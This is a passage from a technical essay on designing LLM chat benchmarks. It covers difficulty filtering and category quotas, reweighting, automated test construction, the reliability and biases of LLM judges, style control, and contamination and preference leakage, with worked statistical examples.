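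Arena-Hard-Auto also predicts human votes better on hard prompts than on English prompts overall. Its Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking of the same 20 models is 93.2% when the ranking uses all English prompts and 96.7% when it uses only hard ones. The Kendall correlation rises from 80.0% to 87.4%. With 20 models, some of this difference could be noise, but it is what one would expect if the filter made the benchmark reflect hard prompts better than ordinary use.

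### WildBench's quotas

Lin and colleagues tried to remove easy tasks without changing the mix of tasks. They started with a million WildChat conversations and dropped queries shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, as well as conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. To reduce repetition, they discarded queries whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, a limit they set by inspecting examples. They also kept only the last conversation from each device.

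GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded a task only if all three models called it easy or very easy. BenchBuilder's threshold is probably much stricter, since fewer than a fifth of Arena prompts reach it. Lin and colleagues then sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, keeping the 12 task categories at roughly their original shares. Human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024.

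If the developer samples by category after filtering, writing keeps its share of the test even when few writing queries survive. In the earlier example, a 500-query test that matched the traffic would need 100 coding queries, 250 writing queries and 150 requests for information. Only one writing query in 20 survives the filter, so the developer would have to start with 5,000 writing queries, which means about 10,000 queries in total. Without quotas, about 3,700 would be enough, but the difference hardly matters to a developer with a log of a million conversations.

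The quotas can't undo the effects of the other steps. The WildBench paper cites "What is the capital of Australia?" as a typical simple task in AlpacaEval. That query has about seven tokens, so the length limit would remove it before any model rated its difficulty. WildBench's queries average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard-Auto and 165 in AlpacaEval. The reviewers also removed nearly a third of the sample after the researchers had matched the categories, so the final shares match the targets only if the removals were spread evenly across categories. The targets themselves are based on WildChat's queries rather than ChatGPT's.

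### Agreement with Arena in 2024

Lin and colleagues checked WildBench against Arena's ratings from May 2024, using 14 models for which they had results on all the benchmarks. One of WildBench's two scoring methods compares each answer with those of three baseline models, and the other grades each answer on its own. The Pearson correlations in the table measure how closely the relationship between WildBench's scores and Arena's ratings fits a straight line.

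| Benchmark (2024 results) | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, pairwise | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.912 |
| WildBench, single grades | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.818 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.868 |

The researchers emphasise the top six models because new models will compete with those. With only six models, however, the 95% interval around Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation of 0.909 runs from about 0.37 to 0.99, which includes WildBench's score. Across all 14 models, the order of the benchmarks depends on the correlation measure. Arena-Hard-Auto comes second by Kendall and last by Pearson.

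These figures also can't show whether the quotas preserved coverage. The ratings come from Arena's hard English prompts, which exclude most easy queries, so a benchmark with no easy queries could match that ranking perfectly. The benchmarks also use different judging methods, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the judging from the effect of the tasks.

AlpacaEval gave a length-corrected win rate of 44.7% to a version of Llama 3 8B trained with a method called SimPO, and only 34.4% to the much larger Llama 3 70B, while WildBench ranked the 70B model higher. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result to its choice of tasks and to weaknesses in its evaluation prompt. But the share of tasks in each category can't explain the reversal by itself. In WildBench's September results, the 70B model leads in all five groups of tasks, by 3.7 points on creative tasks, 4.4 on information,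 9.2 on reasoning and planning, 12.9 on coding and 18.1 on mathematics and data. Weighting these groups differently could shrink its lead to about four points but not reverse it, so the reversal must have another cause, such as different queries within each category or a different way of judging them.

### Reweighting a finished test

If a benchmark already has the wrong mix of categories, its maintainers can correct the score by weighting each query by its category's share of traffic divided by that category's share of the test. In the example, the weights are 0.34 for coding, 2.7 for writing and 1.35 for information, which return the model's score to 48%.

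The correction makes the score noisier, because a few queries now carry most of the weight. Of 500 test queries, about 296 are coding and 93 are writing, and each writing query counts eight times as much as a coding query. The survey statistician Leslie Kish published a formula for the resulting loss in 1965, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) applies to data with selection bias:

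effective number = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

In the example, the effective sample size is 500² / 911, or about 274. The 500 weighted queries are only as precise as 274 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval widens from 4.4 points each way to 5.9. The example thus keeps 55% of its effective size, which is low compared with the 120 reweighted comparisons of language models in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026). The median comparison there kept 90%, and only five kept less than half. A developer who can still choose the queries should use quotas, which give the same mix at full precision.

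### What neither quotas nor weights restore

The example assumed that the model does equally well on easy and hard queries of the same kind. If it doesn't, the discarded queries matter, and they are 86.5% of the traffic. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, points out that no reweighting of the remaining items can make up for items that a fixed rule always excludes. When a filter removes whole queries, a model's lead over the baseline on all traffic is

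lead = (1 − W) × lead on kept queries + W × lead on excluded queries

where W is the excluded share. A win rate of 54% on the test is a lead of about 3.9 points over an even result. With W at 0.865, a deficit of just 0.6 points on the excluded queries would cancel it. The test's own results can't rule out such a small deficit, so the developer would have to sample and judge some of the discarded queries.

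Li measured how often selecting harder questions changes the order in which a benchmark ranks models. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 programming tasks selected from 1,140, partly because most of a panel of models failed them. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 were in a different order on the hard tasks than on the full set. Random subsets of the same size typically reversed between 615 and 975 pairs, so the filter had no clear effect on the order. Li also examined the MMLU questions kept for MMLU-Pro after easy and unsuitable ones were removed. On these, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, far more than the 16 to 39 expected by chance, but most of the excess involved models that were barely better than guessing on the harder questions. Among models that were clearly better than guessing, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

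This is mildly reassuring about filtering within one kind of task. BigCodeBench is entirely about programming, and Li gave the subjects in MMLU the same weights before and after the filter, so neither comparison includes a shift from, say, writing to coding. But both tests have answers that a program can check, and removing easy requests for advice or a letter may have a different effect.

A developer can check whether a filter has changed the mix of queries within a category by clustering them and comparing each cluster's share before and after filtering. *STaD* (2026) reports this check, using 40 clusters, on three sets of questions that the researchers had filtered for quality. On one set, Math-Hard, the correlation between the old and new shares was 0.675. The paper treats this as evidence that the filter was unbiased, but that doesn't follow, because even a perfect correlation allows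 large changes. For example, shares of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% correlate perfectly with shares of 5%, 15%, 35% and 45%, but the difference measure D from the discussion of coverage would show a 15% shift in the mix. The Math-Hard filter also made the set easier for the researchers' test model, which solved 46% of the questions they kept but only 23% of those they removed (calculated by subtraction).

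Preserving every cluster's share would still leave the benchmark without easy queries. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and prove a limit on how misleading the resulting comparison can be:

|lead on the test − lead on the intended queries| ≤ L × M

L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. M is the average distance the test's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended spread. If the lead changes at a steady rate, by at most 20 points over the whole scale, and M is 0.3, then the lead on the test and the lead on the intended queries differ by at most 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. A model that leads by 8 points on the test must then lead by at least 2 on the intended queries, but one that leads by 4 may not lead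 on them at all.

Sun and colleagues found that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks, mostly in fields such as mathematics and coding, had an M of at least 0.1 when compared with an even spread of difficulty. They recommend an even spread only for developers who know nothing about the intended use. The developer of a chat benchmark can consult logs, in which difficulty may be spread far from evenly.

Their second result is that a benchmark with no items in some range of difficulty can't detect some changes within that range, however often the developer repeats the test. They are concerned with improvements during training, but the same reasoning applies to a decline. Suppose a filter removes everything below 0.6 and a new version of a model starts to get simple conversions of miles to kilometres wrong. Its score on the filtered test would stay the same.

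### Building a test as an optimisation problem

Instead of applying one filter after another, a developer can write down what a good test should have and let a program search for the best one. *AutoBencher*, by a different group of Li and colleagues, searches for a topic that maximises

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

subject to the topic being salient, or important enough to include. For questions of knowledge, salience means that the matching Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The researchers set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10, because their measure of separability produces much smaller numbers than the other two.

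In each round of AutoBencher, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the tested model can't see. It then uses the model's results to propose harder topics for the next round. After eight rounds, AutoBencher calculates the full objective for every topic and picks the one with the highest score. A run costs about $15. In history, AutoBencher's questions scored higher than existing human-written tests on novelty (0.39 vs. 0.05), difficulty (0.440 vs. 0.103) and separability (0.042 vs. 0.031), for a total of 1.25 vs. 0.46. Separability contributed only 0.11 of the 0.79 increase, so most of the gain came from harder questions and unexpected rankings.

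This objective does not reward coverage. One of the topics AutoBencher found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro ranked 16th on it, compared with an average rank of 6 in economics. That is useful to know about Gemini Pro, but questions about Fordism are little help in deciding which model is best for economics students, let alone for everyone else. The salience rule excludes obscure topics but does not require the test to include common ones. Li and colleagues suggest diversity and coverage as goals for future work.

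Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, include diversity in their objective. Their benchmark tests safety, hallucination, privacy and needless refusals, not general helpfulness, but a chat benchmark could use the same method. They choose individual items by a weighted sum of four measures:

- difficulty, the share of models that fail the item;
- separability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass;
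- diversity, the smallest distance between the embeddings of any two selected items;
- novelty, the average distance from each selected item to the nearest item in an existing benchmark.

Separability has the highest weight, 5. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the program greedily adds the highest-scoring item that is far enough from all those already selected, then repeats.

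The choice of formula has side effects. If difficulty had a weight of 1, for example, an item that every model fails would score 1 + 5 × 0 = 1 on the first two measures. An item that 80% of models pass would also score 0.2 + 5 × 0.16 = 1, but only the second item helps rank the models. The value of p(1 − p) is also the same whether the stronger or weaker half of the models passes, so an item with a wrong answer key can get a high score.

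Deniz and colleagues use one panel of models to guide item writing, a second to select items and a third for the final ranking. This separation is sensible because Li found that, on BigCodeBench, a model that was one of eight voting on which tasks to keep lost about four points on the selected tasks. Separating the panels doesn't entirely remove this loss, because they share model families. Li also found that when half of a panel came from one family, other models from that family lost about 0.7 points, even though they had no vote.

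### What weights can and cannot settle

Writing the weights down makes a trade-off explicit and lets other researchers change them to see whether the result depends on them. Suppose one topic has a novelty of 0.4, a difficulty of 0.4 and a separability of 0.02, and another has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.06. With AutoBencher's weights, the first topic scores 1.0 and the second 0.9. If the weight on separability were 15 instead of 10, the first would score 1.1 and the second 1.2. A developer could then see that the data did not clearly favour either topic.

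Deniz and colleagues tried different weights on two of their tests. Their quality score combines the share of model pairs that score more than one point apart with how stable the ranking is when the program regenerates the test.

| Selection method | Hallucination | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| Difficulty only | 0.861 | 0.947 |
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.927 |
| Published weights | 0.863 | 0.954 |

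Selecting by difficulty alone achieves most of the improvement over random selection. The published weights add 0.002 and 0.007 to that improvement, less than the standard deviations across random selections (0.012 and 0.009). The researchers conclude that the design is robust to the choice of weights. But the quality score doesn't measure coverage, so it can't show whether adding diversity improved the test's range of items or whether selecting by difficulty alone narrowed it.

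How much separability would justify losing a kind of request depends on who will use the ranking and for what, so no experiment can determine it. A weighted sum allows a large gain on one measure to make up for the complete loss of another, so with enough weight on separability, the highest-scoring test might contain no writing requests. If some writing is essential, it should be a fixed requirement, as salience is in AutoBencher, and the program can then optimise the rest. Diversity cannot replace such a requirement, because it spreads items out regardless of how many people make each kind of request.

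### Three ways to protect coverage

Filtering within categories is the remedy that takes the least extra work. The developer sets each category's share in advance and fills it with difficult queries of that kind, which requires a larger pool of queries but no extra judging. However, the hardest emails may still be fairly easy to write. If most models write them equally well, the half of the test that consists of writing will do little to separate the models. This weakens the benchmark, but it also reflects that the choice of model matters less for half of what users ask.

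Reporting by category lets readers apply their own weights. A programmer can look at the coding score and a novelist at the writing score. These scores are imprecise, though, because each category has only some of the 500 queries in the filtered test. The interval around a 50% win rate would be 5.7 points each way for coding, 9.3 for information and 10.2 for writing. To bring all three down to 4.4 points, the developer would need 500 queries in each category, which would cost about $60 per model at Arena-Hard-Auto's price of about $20 per 500 queries.

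Of the three options, only keeping separate hard and representative sets tests easy queries. The hard set distinguishes strong models, and the representative set is a random sample of real traffic. If a new version of a model mishandles one in 20 of the easy queries that the old version answered well, 500 representative queries would include about 22 such failures and the hard set would include none. Running both sets, at 500 queries each, costs about $40 per model. The representative set will rarely separate two good models, so developers may be tempted to publish only the hard set.

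The first and third remedies work well together. A hard set with quotas avoids the drift towards coding, and a representative set shows whether a lead on difficult queries extends to ordinary ones. The developer should publish the two scores separately. If a model scored 54% on one set and 48% on the other, the average of 51% would not measure its performance on either hard queries or real traffic.

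## Automatic judging of difficult answers

An automatically updated benchmark needs an LLM judge that can assess answers to whatever queries the difficulty filter selects. Most judges can tell which of two apologies is ruder, but deciding which of two long proofs is sound may take as much skill as writing one, and a wrong proof can be fluent, confident and well laid out. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that judges have to become stronger as models' answers become more sophisticated. Harder queries may therefore spread models' scores further apart while making each verdict less trustworthy.

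### Consistency, agreement and correctness

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same answers each time. It agrees with human preference if it picks the answers that people pick. It is correct if it picks the better answer, such as the proof without the mistake. A judge that always chose the first answer would be consistent but right only half the time. Agreement with human preference doesn't guarantee correctness either, because a judge that always agreed with voters would repeat their mistakes. For a poem, the better answer may just be the one readers prefer, but Arena-Hard-Auto's queries are mostly technical, so many of its judge's verdicts can be clearly wrong.

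Two raters who guess will sometimes agree, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally likely verdicts, chance agreement is 50%. A judge that is right 67% of the time therefore has a κ of 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with experts' preferences, 350 from JudgeBench with one objectively correct answer each, and 2,981 from RewardBench with one preferred and one rejected answer each. The table shows six of the judges. The percentages exclude ties, and the ranks are based on κ.

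| Judge | Agreement with experts, MT-Bench | Correct choices, JudgeBench | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 8 | 18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 17 | 5 |

All six judges agree with experts about equally often, but their scores on JudgeBench range from 66% to 96%. A maintainer who chose a judge for its agreement with experts could easily have picked Llama 3.3 70B, which chose the wrong answer on JudgeBench one time in three. It ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Some of this shift is noise, because the judges ranked fifth to fifteenth on MT-Bench are within three points of κ of one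 another, but Llama's JudgeBench score is much too far below the best for noise to explain the gap.

Difficulty also made verdicts less stable. Norman and colleagues showed 16 of the judges each pair of answers in both orders. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o Mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so harder items do not necessarily make a strong judge less consistent.

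Repeating a test doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for consistency across repeated runs, 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

The researchers also emphasise that agreement on MT-Bench exceeds κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance, but chance can't account for most of it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48. A κ of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. The gap probably arises because κ includes the comparisons that people called ties and the agreement figures don't.

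The study used one judging prompt and only English text. The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning in seven models, which might have judged better with it on.

### When the model is better than its judge

The best new model has no stronger model to judge it, and a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they match its answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it matches the judge on 95 questions, while B shares five and matches it on 85. The judge ranks A above B, even though B is more accurate, because it marks models down for correctly answering questions it got wrong.

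*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that marks answers against its own completely reverses the ranking if every tested model is right wherever the judge is. In the paper's experiment, marking ten leading models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, badly scrambled the ranking but did not reverse it. A judge that sees the models' answers may do better, because it can recognise a good solution that it could not have found.

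A judge can be right most of the time and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it is right 85% of the time, its errors could, in the worst case, raise one model's score by 15 points and lower the other's by 15. The ranking would then be certain to be correct only if the true gap exceeded 30 points. For a gap of two points, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

Maintainers can correct a biased judge with a sample of expert verdicts. Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 60% on a large set of queries. On 200 others that experts also assess, the judge gives it 63% and the experts give it 58%. Subtracting the difference brings the estimate down to 55%. Adding the judge's verdicts makes the estimate more precise than the experts' 200 verdicts alone, by the same amount as multiplying the number of expert verdicts by at most

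1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model succeeds. The 200 expert verdicts are then worth at most 400, however many the judge adds. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit from a factor of two to four.

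This condition applies only loosely to chat benchmarks, because a win rate does not measure accuracy. But for all six models that GPT-4 judged on MT-Bench, using it as a judge would have reduced the number of expert verdicts needed for an unbiased score by less than half.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes accounting for the judge's error rates when estimating how many of a model's answers are good. If a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it approves 60% of a model's answers, then half of those answers are good. The estimate depends on using the right error rates, which may differ for a new model or a harder kind of query. The paper's method can use different rates for different kinds of output.

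*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives more direct evidence that judges struggle with tasks they can't do. A large model compared pairs of answers from a smaller one, one written with a user's feedback and the other without it. The judge preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where the judge could have improved the answer itself, and 72.2% where it could not. The second figure is still well above chance, which fits the common argument that comparing answers is easier than writing them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), however, argues that weakness at a task may still make a model a less valid judge of it.

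### Own solutions and checklists

Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own solution first so that it can check the candidates' answers against it. If that solution is wrong, it can have the same effect as the faulty answers in the yes-or-no example. The judge can also check carelessly, as its mistake about the folk tunes showed. It is also unclear whether good solvers make good judges. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between the two abilities and another that argued they need not go together.

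Giving the judge tools may be a better remedy when the answer can be tested. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks. Such a judge could run a program to see if it works, or count the beats in a bar.

WildBench's judge receives a checklist of five to ten questions for each query. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this query covers the length, the data, the references and several other points. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both wrote questions, so that the checklists would not reflect a single model's preferences, and people reviewed the questions.

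In a test by Lin and colleagues, checklists raised the correlation between WildBench's grades for single answers and Arena's ratings from 0.905 to 0.925. A checklist helps the judge detect when an answer has ignored part of the request. It doesn't help much with factual accuracy, because a judge that can't detect invented statistics will still tick the question about factual data. An automatic update would also have to omit or replace the human review.

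### Controlling for length and formatting

WildBench uses a length margin to reduce the advantage of long answers. If the judge rates an answer slightly better than its rival but the answer is more than 500 characters longer, WildBench records a tie. For example, a 2,600-character answer rated slightly better than a 2,000-character one only ties. An answer rated much better wins regardless of length.

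Lin and colleagues chose a margin of 500 because it agreed best with Arena among the five settings they tried. With all three baselines combined, the margin raised the Pearson correlation across 14 models only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.976, and lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.978 to 0.974. It also takes credit away from slightly better answers that are longer for good reason.

Style control, which Li and colleagues adapted from Arena's own rankings, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

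P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)))

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each c measures how much that difference affects the judge's choice. Fitting the formula estimates the c values and the models' strengths together. Li and colleagues used four features, which were answer length and the densities of headings, bold text and lists. They measure length as a relative difference, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), before rescaling it. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 0.02, and 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33. If two models are equally strong and the style terms add up to 0.5, A wins 62% of the time, but the formula attributes the wins above 50% to style.

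To test the method, the researchers told three models to explain everything in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Ordinary score | With more detail | Ordinary, style controlled | With more detail, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

With the instruction to give more detail, Llama's average answer grew from 606 tokens to 834, and its score rose by nine points. After style control, the detailed version of each model scored below the ordinary one. Either the extra detail made the answers worse or the correction was too strong. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by changing length or formatting, but they tried only four simple instructions on three models, which is too few to support that conclusion.

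Correcting for length makes sense only if length doesn't itself make answers better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, then added elaboration (authoritative-sounding phrases with no content) to some of them. Each set had five fully correct answers. Five of the cheaper judges, including GPT-4o Mini, put 50–80% of the correct answers in their top five. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 76–100%. Judging answers in both orders did not help, because it cancels a preference for position but not for elaboration. Most of the stronger judges found all the correct answers without any correction.

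The same correction reduced the share of top summaries that the method identified from 52% to 43% on SummEval, a set of human-scored summaries in which longer ones tended to be better.

Xu and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone can't separate quality from bias if each answer has its own unknown quality and a single fixed length. If a long answer keeps winning, more comparisons won't show whether it is good or merely long. Arena-Hard-Auto is better able to separate the two because it estimates one strength per model across 500 queries, and the difference in length from the baseline varies from query to query. It can still mistake quality for length if models write longer answers when they have more to say.

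### Several judges together

Judges can favour their own family of models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard-Auto ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and four Claude models one place lower. When Li and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the OpenAI models came out 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and the Claude models half a place higher. These shifts are small and might have other causes.

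The combination also raised separability from 87.4% to 89.5% and the Spearman correlation with Arena from 93.2% to 96.5%. Much of the improvement in correlation came from the choice of judge, since Gemini alone reached 95.2%.

Combining judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they always make the same errors. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar rankings on WildBench, and they recommended using just one to save money. Similar rankings could mean that all three judges were right or that they shared biases.

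### Finer grading without harder queries

If strong models all pass a test, maintainers can look for smaller differences between the models' answers instead of writing harder queries. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on four closed-answer tests of programming, school mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. For each test, they chose eight strong models with similar scores.

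SEAL first sorts the eight answers to a task into rough tiers, then runs a knockout tournament. GPT-5.5 judges each match against fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and a checklist. After close matches, it adds a more specific item to the checklist. For a programming task about whether three numbers are all integers, the checklist began with a general item about details that the tests don't cover. Later items covered whether the program rejects 3.0, which has a whole-number value but the wrong data type. Programs that pass the same tests can differ on this.

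SEAL needed about 12 language-model calls per task, compared with 28 for judging every pair. Its rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair, and it picked the same winner on all four tests. Scoring each answer separately took even fewer calls and had correlations of 0.81 to 0.95, but it picked the same winner on only three tests.

These results show that SEAL is a good substitute for judging every pair, but they don't show that its rankings are right, because the same GPT-5.5 judge produced the reference rankings using the same principles. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the all-pairs ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking by accuracy. This could be chance, since there were only eight models and their accuracy was nearly equal. The judge may also have rewarded clear explanations, which are useful but not what the test originally measured.

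Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wide spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. When the judge ranked all eight answers at once, the spread on GSM8K increased nearly 29-fold, compared with about 10-fold for SEAL, but the resulting ranking agreed slightly less with the all-pairs ranking than SEAL's did. On the tool-use test, SEAL's scores were closer together than the original scores.

A finer scale also doesn't guarantee more precise judgement. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 marked answers out of ten. Compared with human scores, its marks formed only three distinguishable groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Even Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finer pairwise verdicts saved only about a fifth of the queries. Finer grading can separate answers again if they differ in ways that matter to users, but otherwise any new separation comes from noise or the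 judge's biases.

### Bias that looks like separability

Suppose two models are equally good, but the first writes the longer answer to 80% of queries, and the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time. The first model wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of comparisons. With 500 queries, the confidence interval runs from about 58% to 66%, which excludes 50%, so the benchmark separates two equally good models. A fair judge would find no difference between them, and the benchmark's separability would be lower.

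In Li and colleagues' tests of Arena-Hard-Auto, Llama 3 70B separated models nearly as well as GPT-4 Turbo but ranked them poorly. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the benchmark separated 81.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% with GPT-4 Turbo. Its agreement with confidence was only 65.6%, compared with 90.9%.

Comparing the judge with human voters exposed that problem, but it can't expose a bias that the voters share. If voters also picked the longer answer 70% of the time, they too would give the first model 62%, and the judge would appear to be perfectly accurate. The published comparisons between Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena suggest that some of their agreement does come from a shared taste in style:

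| Arena-Hard-Auto scores | Arena votes used for comparison | Agreement with confidence | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Hard English prompts | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Uncorrected | Hard English prompts, style controlled | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Style controlled | Hard English prompts, style controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% |

When the researchers removed the effect of style from the votes but not from the benchmark, both measures fell. The drops are small for a set of 20 models, but they are in the direction a shared bias would produce. The 98.6% correlation reported in the paper's abstract depends on controlling for style in both the votes and the benchmark. Even then, voters and the judge could both favor answers that sound confident or make false claims that neither checks.

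Such a bias can make a good correction look harmful. Xu and colleagues also tested their length correction on Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, which favors detail. With the correction, their method identified 52% of the top answers, down from 58%. The GPT-4 ranking can't show whether the correction made the method worse at judging quality or only removed a preference it shared with GPT-4.

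Detecting a shared bias requires pairs of answers whose relative quality is known in advance. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini pairs with the same content, it chose the more elaborate version every time. Norman and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o Mini. The results are compatible because GPT-4o Mini penalised obvious padding and favoured only text that seemed to add substance, a preference that a test based on length alone can miss.

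To test for correctness, maintainers can add pairs of a right answer and a persuasive wrong one. They can also use a small set of trusted verdicts to decide whether to correct for style. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In their trials, the rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more verdicts, but with 40 it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time. The trusted verdicts have to come from people or a stronger judge, and a stronger judge may not exist for the newest models.

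## Contamination and fitting to the test

A judge's biases and the peculiarities of a benchmark's queries do more damage once developers train models to fit them. Developers can end up with an inflated score in four ways, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

### Four routes to an inflated score

Suppose one of a benchmark's 500 queries asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Contamination occurs when a model has trained on that query or a near copy, such as the same request in Spanish. This can happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are published. A developer can also fit a model to the test without training on any test item. She could train it on thousands of other requests from the website that supplied the benchmark's queries, or submit 20 versions of the model and publish only the best score.

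The effect of contamination is limited by the number of leaked queries. If a share c of the queries has leaked, and the model wins w₁ of the comparisons on those and w₀ on the rest, the inflation is

c × (w₁ − w₀)

If 50 of a benchmark's 500 queries have leaked, and a model's win rate is 90% on those and 50% on the rest, its score is 4 points too high. Training on similar requests can raise the win rate on all 500 queries, not just the leaked ones. Some of that gain may be real improvement. If the model's win rate rises by 10 points on the benchmark and by 2 points on the requests of its intended users, the other 8 points are distribution overfitting.

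### What leaks when there is no right answer

When a multiple-choice question leaks, a model can memorise the correct letter. Leaks also help with open-ended requests, such as planning a week in Lisbon. The developer can generate a hundred itineraries, ask a strong model or a travel writer to pick the best, and train on that one. A leaked checklist is even more useful because it lists what the judge will look for. These advantages apply only to the leaked query and others much like it.

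A model can learn the judge's preferences without seeing any test items, and those preferences apply to every query, including ones that nobody has written yet. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts from a public training collection. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against one another on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

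The measure of bias is how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from both teachers, as a percentage of that average. For example, if GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's 64% of the time, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student 36% of the time, the average is 50% and the excess is 14/50, or 28%. The final score is the average excess for the two students. On Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 28.7% with Mistral as the student and 37.1% with Qwen. GPT-4o and Llama scored only −1.5% and 1.0%, respectively, which could mean that neither favoured its own student or that the two judges have similar preferences. The bias was stronger on subjective questions, which are common in chat benchmarks.

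The measure compares judges with each other, not with people, so it shows that a teacher's preferences pass to its students but not which judge is closer to what users want.

### Training on Arena conversations

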